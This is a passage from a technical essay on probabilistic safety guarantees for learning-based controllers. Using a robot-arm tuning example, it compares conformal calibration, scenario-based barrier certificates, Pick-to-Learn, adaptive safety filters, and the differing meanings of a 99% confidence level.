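The method needs a lot of data. With ε = 0.01 and 99 calibration errors, $q$ is the largest error, and with fewer than 99 there is no finite $q$. An engineer limited to 30 runs can't guarantee a violation probability below 1 in 31, even if all 30 go to calibration. Calibration therefore suits fleets of similar machines, or controllers that record an error at every time step, better than it suits tuning a single arm. The 1% violation probability is an average over gains and possible calibration sets, and it applies to the next reading,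 including noise, rather than to the true margin.

### From errors to regions

The simplest way to turn this limit into a region is to admit every gain at which it is at least zero:

$$S = \{a : \hat g(a) - q \geq 0\}.$$

When the noise depends on the input, a single $q$ is too large at gains with little noise and too small at gains with a lot, just like a bound on pooled simulated errors. Dividing each error by an estimate of the spread at its gain, then calibrating the ratios, addresses this. If the estimate is correct, the allowance is 2.3 mm at gain 0.30, where errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and 2.3 cm at gain 0.9, where the standard deviation is 1 cm. The overall 1% failure rate holds even if the estimate is wrong, but failures may then concentrate at some gains.

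Sometimes the records show only whether each run was safe. For such data, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification*, define the conformal safety region. They start with a classifier whose boundary can be moved by changing one number, and score each possible label of an input by how strongly the classifier disagrees with it. Suppose a classifier for the arm predicts "safe" below a gain of 0.70. The label "safe" then has the score $a - 0.70$ and the label "unsafe" has the score $0.70 - a$. The engineer computes the score of the true label for every calibration run and takes the same quantile as before, $s_\varepsilon$. A label is plausible at a gain if its score there is at most $s_\varepsilon$, and the region contains the gains at which "safe" is the only plausible label:

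$$\Sigma_\varepsilon = \{a : s(a, \text{safe}) \leq s_\varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ s(a, \text{unsafe}) > s_\varepsilon\}.$$

If $s_\varepsilon$ is 0.08, the region contains all gains below 0.62. Between 0.62 and 0.78 both labels are plausible, and above 0.78 only "unsafe" is. An unsafe run falls inside the region only if the method has ruled out its true label, which happens with probability at most ε.

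In one test, Carlevaro and colleagues generated two overlapping clouds of points, one safe and one unsafe, with 10% outliers in each. They trained a classifier on 3,000 points, calibrated it on 5,000 and applied it to 10,000 new ones. When they lowered ε from 0.5 to 0.05, the region shrank, and the zone where both labels were plausible grew. At ε = 0.5, many borderline points had no plausible label. The test illustrates how the region responds to ε, but artificial clouds are weak evidence about real machines. Their practical application, detecting attackers who hide data in internet domain-name lookups, was not a control problem either.

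The related probabilistic safety region comes from Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*. It is a region $S_\varepsilon$ for which, with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr\{x \text{ is unsafe and } x \in S_\varepsilon\} \leq \varepsilon.$$

To build a safe region, the engineer moves the classifier's boundary until few unsafe calibration points remain inside. It is enough to use $\frac{7.47}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ calibration points, of which just under a fraction ε/2 may be unsafe and inside the region. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, 5,161 points are enough, with up to 25 unsafe ones inside. If the engineer allowed none inside, 688 points would be enough, but a single outlier could then shrink the region drastically.

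This guarantee limits how often a random input is both unsafe and inside the region, not how often an input inside the region is unsafe. If the region contains only a tenth of the inputs in use, a violation probability of 1% allows 10% of the inputs inside it to be unsafe. Carlevaro and colleagues describe their bound as conditional on being in the region, but the formula doesn't condition on that. The conformal safety region has the same limitation. Both methods also need examples of failure to learn from, so an engineer usually needs a simulator or records of past accidents.

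### Barrier certificates from recorded disturbances

A region over states requires some knowledge of where the machine goes next. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, assume that the engineer knows the dynamics $f$ but not the distribution of the disturbances, and has a record of $M$ independent ones. Their method searches for a barrier function $h$, a polynomial in the state that is zero or negative everywhere outside the allowed set and satisfies

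$$h(f(x, d_j)) \geq \gamma\, h(x)$$

for every allowed state $x$ and every recorded disturbance $d_j$, where γ is a constant such as 0.99. The safe region contains the allowed states at which $h$ is positive. If the machine starts there, every recorded disturbance takes it to another state at which $h$ is positive, so it stays in the region.

New disturbances may differ from the recorded ones, and here Wu and colleagues apply the scenario approach to real data. If the polynomial has $m$ coefficients and

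$$M \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right),$$

then, with confidence $1-\delta$, the machine stays in the region for $k$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. They also derive a bound from the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. For a polynomial with 15 coefficients, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the scenario bound requires 4,382 disturbances and the VC bound about 66,000. The VC version also covers only a single step.

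The table shows their results for a nonlinear system with two states and a polynomial of this size. The sample sizes follow from the scenario formula with δ = 0.001.

| Allowed failure per step, ε | Disturbances needed | Share of allowed states in the region | Guaranteed safety over five steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 85.8% | 3.1% | 3.5 s |
| 0.1 | 439 | 69.1% | 59.0% | 9.6 s |
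| 0.05 | 877 | 66.5% | 77.4% | 28.6 s |
| 0.01 | 4,382 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 462.7 s |

Making the guarantee much stricter shrinks the region surprisingly little here. A worst-case calculation that allowed for every possible disturbance found no region with this polynomial, and certified 45% of the allowed states with a larger one. The worst-case guarantee is stronger, though, because it has no time limit. Across ten simulated systems, the worst-case calculation found a region for three and the sampled method for seven. The sampled method found no region for a model of a jet engine, even at ε = 0.99.

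At ε = 0.01, the guarantee falls to 37% after 100 steps. The engineer would need an ε of about 0.0001 and about 440,000 disturbances to guarantee 99% over 100 steps. Each disturbance adds a constraint to a problem that took nearly eight minutes to solve with 4,382 disturbances.

Wu and colleagues offer a faster version in which the barrier condition has to hold only on average over the disturbances. The optimization then takes about a second, but the formula requires more than 8 million disturbances at the settings they used for the same system, and the guarantee covers only one step. With a degree-8 polynomial, the certified chance of failure in that step averaged 16.5% over the allowed states, compared with 15.5% when they gave the method the true distribution. Not knowing the distribution therefore added only about one percentage point, and most of the 16.5% came from the barrier method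 itself.

Both versions require bounded disturbances, so they don't cover unbounded noise, such as Student's t noise. All the tests used simulated disturbances with known bounds.

### Calibrating a learned model of the machine

When the dynamics are unknown, an engineer can learn a model of them and calibrate its errors. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train one neural network to predict the next state and another to control the machine. The first network predicts a whole run from a given starting state. Calibration on 1,000 recorded runs then gives the size of a zone around each predicted state that should contain the true one. The starting state passes if none of these zones touches an unsafe state.

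They repeat the check for $N$ = 2,000 new starting states. If a fraction $v$ of these pass, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at no less than

$$\left(v - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta),$$

where α is the chance that a run leaves its zones. They set α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so even if every starting state passes, the theorem certifies only 83%. A controller with the best possible certificate could still fail in one run out of six.

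The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the zones hold with 90% probability from each starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. A weaker argument avoids the problem. A run can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or the run leaves its zones, so the probability of an unsafe run is at most the sum of those two probabilities. The engineer then subtracts 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9, which lowers the highest possible certificate only from 0.829 to 0.826.

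Ma and colleagues also train the controller to pass the check. Their algorithm, ReCORS, rewards narrow zones that stay away from unsafe states, and as training succeeds, it tries to certify longer periods. They tested it in seven simulated settings: balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane, flying a drone in two dimensions, flying a drone in three dimensions, flying the two-dimensional drone with a nonlinear distance limit, driving a car to a goal among hazards, and controlling a running robot. They compared it with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning (PPOLag, PCPO, CRPO, P3O and RESPO).

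On the cart, none of the baselines had a useful certificate beyond 20 steps, or one second, while ReCORS had one for at least 50. In the two drone tasks with linear limits, RESPO and CRPO kept their certificates about as long as ReCORS, but only because their drones learned to stay in place, which earned almost no reward. On the running robot, PPOLag and CRPO earned more reward than ReCORS but were less safe. ReCORS was the only method trained to obtain certificates, so its advantage on them is expected. Its safety over runs much longer than the certified period is better evidence, because it violated the limits far less often than the baselines or about as rarely as the best of them.

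### Designing and certifying on the same data

Setting aside 999 of 3,000 runs leaves a third less data for the model. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss with Pick-to-Learn, a method adapted from machine learning. Pick-to-Learn repeatedly applies whatever design method the engineer already uses. It starts with a rough design and an empty training list. At each step, it finds the recorded case that the current design handles worst, adds it to the list, and redesigns from the list alone. It stops when the design satisfies the requirement in every case not on the list.

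The remaining cases then serve as a test set, because the same list would have produced the same design without them. But the engineer did not choose them in advance, and the loop stopped precisely because they passed, so an ordinary test-set formula would be too optimistic. For $N$ cases, of which $k$ ended up on the list, the correct bound on the violation probability is $\varepsilon = 1 - t$, where $t$ is the solution between 0 and 1 of

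$$\binom{N}{k}\,t^{\,N-k} = \frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}\binom{j}{k}\,t^{\,j-k}.$$

This is almost the wait-and-judge equation, with the list replacing the support scenarios. A short list gives a low ε because most of the data remain as evidence.

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal prediction and with a held-out test set, on a simulated oscillator with a random starting state. They used each method to construct a set from 2,000 final states that would contain most new ones. Pick-to-Learn's bound on the chance of landing outside averaged 3.4%, at 99% confidence. For the other two methods, they tried nine ways of splitting the data and kept the smallest set whose certificate roughly matched. The typical set had an area of 0.362 with Pick-to-Learn, 0.410 with conformal prediction and 0.406 with the test set. Over 20,000 repetitions, new states also landed outside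 Pick-to-Learn's set less often, so its smaller sets did not come from accepting more risk. The comparison is fair, if anything generous to the other methods, but a reduction of 11 or 12% on one two-dimensional problem is modest for an algorithm that has to redo the design repeatedly.

The advantage was greater when data were scarce. In another simulation, a drone had to reach a target without entering forbidden areas in gusty wind. With 50 recorded gust sequences, Pick-to-Learn certified a success probability of 64% on average. A standard method that first builds a set of models guaranteed to contain the true one certified 38%, and both figures are too low for flying near people.

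### When the controller changes the data

The main objection to calibration is that the distribution of a learning controller's data changes as it learns. Suppose the engineer calibrates on 999 runs at gain 0.30, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and gets a $q$ of 2.3 mm. If the tuning algorithm then moves to gain 0.9, where the standard deviation is 10 mm, 41% of the errors exceed $q$ instead of 1%, and the engineer could not have predicted this from the calibration set.

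Even when the calibration gains are drawn from the whole range, an algorithm that picks the gain with the highest predicted margin tends to pick one whose prediction is too high. The 1% figure then holds for a random gain but not for the chosen one.

Some methods avoid the objection by calibrating on things that the controller can't influence. Wu and colleagues use recorded disturbances, and so do Paccagnan and colleagues in their drone test, since the wind is the same whichever controller is flying. But the engineer needs a good model of the drone to work out what a new controller would have done in that wind. This approach also fails if the disturbance reacts to the machine, as a pedestrian reacts to a car. Ma and colleagues certify a finished controller, so the calibration runs and future runs use the same controller. If the engineer changes it afterwards, the certificate no longer applies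 and the engineer has to calibrate again.

### Correcting for the shift

An engineer who wants to keep learning while the machine operates can give more weight to calibration errors from similar conditions. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) does this for a controller that plans several steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics. The weight of each calibration error shrinks exponentially with the distance between the state and action where it occurred and those being planned. The new, still unknown error gets a weight of 1 and is treated as infinite. If all the recorded errors are far away, the infinite error has most of the total weight, and the method gives no finite limit on the error.

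Suppose the weights halve with every 0.1 of gain, and all 999 calibration runs were at gain 0.30. At gain 0.6, each run has a weight of 1/8, and $q$ becomes the 997th smallest error instead of the 990th. At gain 0.7, the weights are 1/16, the infinite error makes up 1.6% of the total, and a violation probability of 1% can no longer be guaranteed. Refusing to certify gain 0.7 is sensible, but at gain 0.6, $q$ has risen only from 2.3 mm to about 2.7 mm. If the errors there have a standard deviation of 5 mm, 29% of them exceed $q$.

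The theorem of Srinivasan and colleagues accounts for this by subtracting a coverage gap from the guarantee:

$$\Pr\{\text{the limit holds}\} \geq 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i} \tilde w_i\, d_i,$$

where α is the violation probability the engineer asked for, $\tilde w_i$ is the share of the total weight given to calibration error $i$, and $d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes when that error and the new one swap places. If the errors are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero. Otherwise the engineer would need to know the errors in the new conditions to compute the gap, and that is exactly what is missing. Weighted calibration therefore gives up a guarantee with a known number in it.

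The method also trains a neural network to predict the size and shape of the model's error for each state and action. The size cancels out in Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, which divides all the calibration errors by the spread predicted for the new conditions and then multiplies the result by the same spread. The network therefore determines only the directions in which the limit is wide or narrow, and the weights determine its overall size. In simulations of a car with four state variables and a quadcopter with twelve, the method was safer than both a planner with one fixed error bound and a planner that ignored model error, especially outside the training data. These results support the controller as a whole, but not any particular failure rate.

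Adaptive calibration reacts to errors as they happen and does not try to predict them. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use it in a safety filter that chooses at each step between a task controller and a cautious backup. A learned function scores the safety of the task controller's command. The filter subtracts an allowance for error from this score, and switches to the backup if the result is too low. The next observation gives a better estimate of how safe the command was, which shows whether the allowance was large enough. The filter then updates the violation probability that sets the next allowance:

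$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where α is the target rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0495, which makes the filter more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. It takes 99 successes to make up for one miss, and this is what pulls the long-run miss rate towards 1%. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the backup takes over.

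This works for any sequence of errors, including one that the controller itself has caused, but it guarantees nothing about any particular step. With these settings, starting from $\alpha_1$ = 0.01, the theorem limits the miss rate to 2% only after 2,080 steps. After a long period of unusually accurate predictions, $\alpha_t$ may have risen to 0.3. It then takes about six misses in a row to bring it down to zero, and that many misses close to an obstacle could cause a collision.

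A miss in the theorem is an error in the learned safety score, not necessarily an accident, and the score may itself be wrong about the real danger. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not certify that the backup is safe. In two simulated driving tasks, their filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed switching threshold, most clearly in conditions unlike the training data.

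Another option is to restrict how far each change of controller can shift the errors. Suppose a change alters the probability of any event by at most $r$. A limit calibrated at $\varepsilon$ then fails with probability at most $\varepsilon + r$, so an engineer who wants 1% and knows that $r$ is at most 0.5% can calibrate at 0.5%. This bounds the failure rate for the next step, but it is useful only for very small changes. If the errors are Gaussian and a new gain increases their spread by 10%, $r$ is already 4.6%. The bound on $r$ alone then cannot guarantee 1% for any finite limit, although the true failure rate of the old limit would rise only from 1% to 1.7%.

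An engineer who knew that the errors would only stretch could make the allowance 10% larger, but that assumes something about the shape of the distribution, which calibration was supposed to avoid. Without that assumption, the engineer has to change the controller in small steps and recalibrate after each one, which takes at least 199 new runs per step at the 0.5% level.

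## What must be predictable, and what the confidence level refers to

The meaning of a 99% confidence level depends on the predictability criterion, which is the event that the prediction has to get right. It also depends on what would vary if the engineer could start again: the machine, the noise, the simulated draws or the calibration data. For example, an engineer can claim 99% confidence for both a calibrated limit that fails for 1% of new runs and a Gaussian process band that fails for 1% of possible noise sequences, but the two claims mean different things.

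### Events a designer can require

The weakest criterion requires the band to contain the true margin at one gain, which the engineer chooses in advance. A stricter one requires the band to contain it at every gain at once. Before any readings are taken, the arm's Gaussian process band with β = 2 and a length scale of 0.2 has a 95% probability of containing the margin at gain 0.5, but only about a 75% probability of containing the whole curve. Raising the probability for the whole curve to 95% requires a β of about 2.7.

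An engineer who uses only one gain, fixed beforehand, can work with β = 2. This doesn't work for SafeOpt because it chooses each gain from the data, so nobody knows beforehand where the band has to be right. Its proofs therefore require the band to hold everywhere. That is stricter than necessary for safety, since a run is unsafe only if the lower limit is too high at a gain the algorithm tries.

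For regions over states, the designer can instead require the learned model's error to stay below a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, build a safety filter that uses this criterion. Their model predicts the next state from the current state and command. For each state and command, a confidence map gives the set of prediction errors that are plausible given the data. This set is large where data are scarce. Before passing on a command, the filter plans a backup route, with a fixed number of steps, to a set of states already known to be safe. It rejects any route through places where the map includes errors above a fixed limit. The remaining places are called the confident subspaces. Because the filter plans only within them, the limit can be much smaller than if it had to hold for every state. If the filter finds no new route, the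 machine follows the rest of the previous route.

The filter also keeps each planned route away from the safety limits, by a distance that grows along the route. The theorem guarantees that, for any choice of this distance, a small enough error limit keeps the machine safe at all times, with the probability the designer chose for the map. It assumes that the filter finds a route at the start and that feedback can pull the machine back towards a planned route.

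The map must contain the true error at every time step. The model's unknown parameters don't change while the machine runs, so if they lie in some set with a probability of 99%, there is also a 99% probability that a map built from that set contains the true error at every step.

In simulation, the filter let a learning algorithm swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing the limit of 185. This took eight attempts, or 30 seconds of operation. Without the filter, the same algorithm broke the limit. But the map here extended only one standard deviation in each direction, which would cover a Gaussian error in one state variable about 68% of the time at a single step. The example shows that the filter can work, but it does not support any particular probability.

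What the machine's owner cares about is that the state never leaves the permitted set. Wabersich and Zeilinger write this as

$$\Pr\{x(k) \in X \ \text{ and } \ u(k) \in U \ \text{ for all } k \geq 0\} \geq p,$$

where $x(k)$ and $u(k)$ are the state and command at step $k$, and $X$ and $U$ are the permitted ones. The other criteria matter because they help to prove this one. They are not necessary for it, since a machine can stay safe by luck or thanks to a large margin while its model is wrong.

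### What varies behind the 99%

Suppose a method always fails on one arm in a hundred, because that arm has an unusual margin curve, and never fails on the other 99. If the probability refers to the curve, the method is 99% safe, even though repeating the experiments on the unusual arm with fresh noise would lead to another failure. If the probability refers to the noise, the method must be 99% safe on each arm separately, so it does not qualify.

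Tokmak and colleagues call the first kind of guarantee marginal with respect to the unknown function, and the second worst-case. Their 2026 method accepts the marginal kind because it leaves them more freedom to model the function, though they consider worst-case guarantees desirable when safety is paramount.

The table shows what an engineer can conclude from "99%" under each approach. The last column gives the largest sum of failure probabilities that the guarantee allows over 20 experiments (or 20 control steps, for the limits on moments).

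| Approach | What varies | What 99% means | Largest chance of any failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process prior, new band after each experiment | The margin curve | Given the readings, the curve lies in the current band with probability 99% | 20% |
| Gaussian process with a norm bound | The noise | For every curve within the norm bound, 99% of noise sequences give bands that all hold | 1% |
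| Fixed bounds | Nothing | There is no percentage: the region is safe if the bounds are correct | 0% |
| Limits on moments | The disturbances | The next state is safe with probability 99% | 20% |
| Sampling, with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1% | The simulated draws and the real case | With 99.9% confidence in the draws, at most 1% of new cases fall outside the band | 22% |
| Calibration | The calibration set and the new run | Averaged over calibration sets, 99% of new runs respect the limit | 20% |

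Each entry holds only under the assumptions of its approach, so the 0% for fixed bounds doesn't make them the safest choice. The calibration entry also requires that the 20 experiments come from the same source as the calibration runs, which is usually false while a controller is learning.

### Twenty experiments at 10% each

A safety guarantee for each experiment does not determine the probability that all of them are safe. Suppose that each of 20 experiments has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 20 are safe is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If one bad band would cause all the failures together, it is 90%. If failures tend not to coincide, it can be zero.

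The engineer can keep the total chance of failure to at most 10%, however the failures depend on one another, by allowing each of the 20 experiments a 0.005 chance of failure. Proving that the failures are independent would raise this allowance only to 0.00525, so it is hardly worth the effort. If the series has no planned end, the allowed chances must shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. If they are proportional to $1/t^2$, the 20th experiment is allowed only a 0.00015 chance of failure.

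The risk doesn't need to be divided among experiments when a single event makes all of them safe. The sub-Gaussian band holds with a single δ at all gains and after any number of readings, so its guarantee is the same for 20 experiments as for 2,000. The same is true of a confidence map built from a set that contains the true parameters. But the risk accumulates when new noise can break the guarantee at each experiment.

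### Does the noise-sampling proof cover a whole run?

Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method simulates measurement errors and uses the largest as a bound on the next real one. They claim safety for the whole run. With their settings of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the probability that all experiments are safe should be 90%, with 99.9% confidence in the simulated draws, but the published proof does not establish this whole-run guarantee.

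It correctly begins with error bounds that are reliable at every iteration. But the method divides only δ among the iterations, not ε, so the 10% applies again to every reading.

The next step concerns the band. After $t$ readings, the proof needs

$$\sqrt{e_1^2 + \dots + e_t^2} \ \leq\ \sqrt{\bar e_1^2 + \dots + \bar e_t^2},$$

where $e_i$ is the real error in reading $i$ and $\bar e_i$ is its simulated bound. It gets this by assuming that all the errors lie within their bounds at once. The earlier result covers only one error at a time, and for 20 independent errors it guarantees only 12%.

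The proof then moves from "at every iteration, the probability of safety is at least 90%" to "with probability at least 90%, every iteration is safe". The 20-experiment example satisfies the first statement but violates the second, so this step is invalid without a further argument.

How much the gap matters depends on the noise. Averaged over the draws, a new error exceeds the largest of $m$ simulated ones with probability $1/(m+1)$. The method uses 71 draws at the first iteration and 128 at the 20th, so the probability that all 20 errors stay within their bounds is about 83%. Over the 200 iterations of the simulated robot-arm search, it falls to about a quarter.

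This does little harm for Gaussian noise with a constant spread. The bounds are typically at least 2.6 standard deviations, so after a few readings their combined size far exceeds that of the errors. The inequality then holds at all iterations simultaneously with a probability of about 98%, above the theorem's 90%.

Input-dependent noise can remove this slack. If each new gain is far noisier than all the earlier ones, the latest error dominates the sum, and the inequality fails whenever that error exceeds its bound. This happens in about 17% of series of 20 experiments, more than the 10% the theorem allows. The band can still contain the margin when the inequality fails, so 17% is not a crash rate, but the proof gives no better guarantee for this kind of noise, which the method is meant to handle.

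Dividing ε among the experiments as well fixes this. For 20 planned experiments, each error may then exceed its bound with a probability of 0.005, which requires 1,976 draws per iteration. The chance that any of the 20 errors exceeds its bound is at most 10.1%, including the risk of unrepresentative draws. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the typical bound rises from about 2.6 to 3.6 mm. The larger bound would slow exploration somewhat, but the draws take almost no computing time.

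Tokmak and colleagues are more careful about their 2026 method, which also simulates the function. They claim safety only for each fixed iteration and call their gradual reduction of δ heuristic. They explain that the distribution of the simulated curves changes with every reading, so the argument that worked for the noise bounds doesn't carry over directly. The engineer could still add up the chances of failure if the curves came from the exact Bayesian posterior at each iteration, because all these posteriors follow from one prior. This is not generally true of the fitted distributions that the method uses. Even with the exact posterior, the engineer would have to divide ε among the experiments to keep the total at 10%.

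### One calibration set or the average of many

The calibration approach also gives a guarantee that holds only on average. The arm's calibrated limit, the 990th smallest of 999 errors, holds for 99% of new runs on average over possible calibration sets, but the engineer has just one set. The coverage, which is the share of new runs for which the limit holds, varies from one calibration set to another. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that for independent errors without ties, the coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(990, 10).

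Across calibration sets, the true coverage has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. In 90% of calibration sets, the true failure rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6%. It exceeds the nominal 1% in 46% of sets and exceeds 2% in about one in 200. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this coverage distribution, whereas the lower tail determines how often an engineer gets a bad calibration set. With only 99 runs and the largest error as the limit, mean coverage is still 99%, but the failure rate exceeds 2% in 14% of calibration sets.

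Good and bad calibration sets roughly balance out if the engineer recalibrates every week, but not if the engineer calibrates once and then uses the limit for ten years. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes the alternative, a calibration-conditional certificate, in which the failure rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration set. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the engineer has to use the 998th smallest of the 999 errors instead of the 990th. For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 mm, this raises the allowance from about 2.3 to 2.9 mm, which seems a small increase for most machines.

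This certificate has the same two numbers as the sampling approach because the theories behind them are connected. An earlier paper with almost the same title, *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025), derives results of this kind from scenario theory, and some results of scenario theory from conformal prediction.

Even with a fixed calibration set, coverage is averaged over gains. If a tenth of runs use high gains and 10% of those fail, while the others never fail, the overall failure rate is 1%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this average from coverage at each input, which is a stronger requirement. The stronger requirement is the relevant one for the arm if a customer always uses the same high gain.

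The distinction also affects what a test measures. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the share of successes in a finite test varies with both the calibration set and the test runs. Adding test runs reduces only the variation they cause. A long test of one calibrated limit therefore measures that limit's own failure rate, which could be 1.4% without contradicting the 99% average success rate. To estimate the average, the engineer would have to repeat the calibration as well.

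### Two confidence settings in one controller

A designer can also use one probability to compute the region and another to decide when to stop trusting it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues introduced this design in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). They assume the machine's dynamics are known except for a disturbance that depends on the state, which they model with a Gaussian process.

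The first setting, $p$, is the probability that the disturbance at any single state lies in an interval around its estimate. With $p = 0.95$, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. The method treats safety as a game in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance from the interval at every moment. The safe region contains the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. A higher $p$ widens the interval, so the region shrinks and may become empty. A lower $p$ enlarges the region but makes the true disturbance more likely to lie outside the interval.

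The second setting, $\lambda_0$, applies while the machine runs. Recomputing the region takes seconds or minutes, but the Gaussian process can be updated with new readings immediately. The controller uses these readings to update the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies in the old interval. If this probability falls below $\lambda_0$, the safety controller takes over, even in the middle of the region. $\lambda_0$ does not affect the computed region, but a higher value shrinks the part of it where the learning algorithm keeps control.

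The shift in the estimated disturbance that triggers the safety controller depends on both $p$ and $\lambda_0$. If new readings shift the estimate but leave its standard deviation unchanged, the controller takes over after a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations with $p = 0.95$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.8$. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases this to 1.7, and lowering $\lambda_0$ to 0.5 at $p = 0.95$ increases it to almost 2. A designer who wants a large region can choose a low $p$, but has to accept frequent interventions or a low $\lambda_0$. The updated probability starts at $p$, so $\lambda_0$ has to be below $p$ for the learning algorithm to act at all.

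Both settings refer to the disturbance at one state, not to the probability that a whole flight is safe, and Fisac and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as local. They also derive a global version, which requires the interval to be right at more than one state but not at every state. The safety score from the game has contour lines, like height on a map, and a machine that starts well inside the region must cross every contour between itself and the edge before it can fail. The interval therefore only has to be right along one of these contours. The controller takes over when the probability that such a contour exists falls below a threshold. The numerical methods available for computing this probability could handle only about 25 points at a time, so the experiments used the local version.

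In one experiment, with $p = 0.95$, a quadrotor used its first ten seconds of flight data to compute a new region that turned out to be too large. The readings soon deviated from the model, and the safety controller repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better region was ready. In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor avoided the disturbed air with the second setting active, but hit the ground several times without it. These few flights make a good case for checking the model during operation, but they can't show whether the percentages are accurate.

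### When every candidate seems safe

A guarantee that holds for each gain separately also does not necessarily hold for the gain that an algorithm selects. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) consider an algorithm that may return any solution it calculates to be safe with confidence 1 − δ. If it calculates that confidence from a likelihood or a standard bound on sampling error, it can return an unsafe solution with probability as high as δ times the number of candidates.

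Suppose 100 gains are all slightly unsafe, and the engineer tests each with a procedure that wrongly passes an unsafe gain 1% of the time. If the tests are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gain passes. An algorithm that returns the best gain among those that passed will therefore return an unsafe one 63% of the time.

The argument does not apply to a Bayesian probability computed from a correct prior. If every candidate has a 99% probability of being safe given the data, so does whichever one the algorithm selects, because the selection uses the same data. This advantage disappears if the prior is wrong. A band that holds at every gain at once also holds at the selected gain.

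Thomas and colleagues prefer to constrain the algorithm itself, requiring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, it does not return an unsafe solution. One way to achieve this is for the algorithm to choose a single candidate using one part of the data and test it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the user keeps the existing controller. In a simulated insulin-dosing task with 200 trials, an algorithm designed on this principle never returned a treatment policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The safe algorithm found improvements with three to six months of data.

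The insulin algorithm could evaluate a new policy using data collected under the old one. For the arm, testing a candidate gain may require running the arm at that gain before knowing whether it is safe. Splitting the data therefore suits machines whose old records are informative about new settings. Otherwise, the engineer needs a band that holds for all gains simultaneously.

### What would settle the choice

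The right definition of the confidence level depends on what repeats in use and who bears the loss. A laboratory with one expensive arm needs a limit on the chance of any failure on that arm during the whole series of experiments. A manufacturer that tunes thousands of arms and pays for the broken ones can use a chance of failure averaged over arms, but a customer who buys one may reasonably want a stronger guarantee. Where a failure could injure someone, an average over inputs is hard to defend if the same people always work beside the machine at its most dangerous setting.

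An engineer could settle part of this with data by repeating the entire tuning process many times on each of several arms, real or realistically simulated, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates are similar, an average over arms is also roughly right for each arm, and the choice between the two definitions hardly matters. If a few arms fail far more often than the rest, as the worst function did in the SafeOpt test with β = 2, the average understates the risk for their owners. The engineer could also use the same records to check how often failures occur together within a series, and therefore whether dividing the risk among the experiments is necessary or merely cautious.

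## Whether one measurement is enough

An engineer can rely on a single measurement by taking one reading for each gain, tracking one safety quantity, or checking safety at one moment. Each of these shortcuts is sometimes justified, and some are much harder to avoid than others.

### Repeat a run or try another gain?

One reading is enough when its plausible error is small compared with the margin. Suppose the arm's readings scatter by 1 mm. If the first reading is 8 mm inside the limit, a second run at the same gain adds little, but if it is only 1 mm inside, the engineer can't yet tell whether the gain is safe.

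Averaging $n$ readings with independent errors divides the scatter by $\sqrt{n}$. Halving the scatter takes four readings, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (Binois and Larson, 2025) uses this rule to save computing time, since a Gaussian process can treat $n$ repeats as one reading with $1/n$ of the variance. The rule requires errors with a finite variance. When the tails are extremely heavy, as in Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, an average of 100 readings scatters as much as a single one.

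Suppose the engineer can make at most ten runs and already knows that gains from 0.20 to 0.40 are safe. The engineer could run gain 0.30 ten times, or run ten evenly spaced gains from 0.21 to 0.39 once each. The table uses the same Gaussian process as before and assumes that every reading is 0.8 cm. The last column gives the region that the readings alone certify at β = 2.

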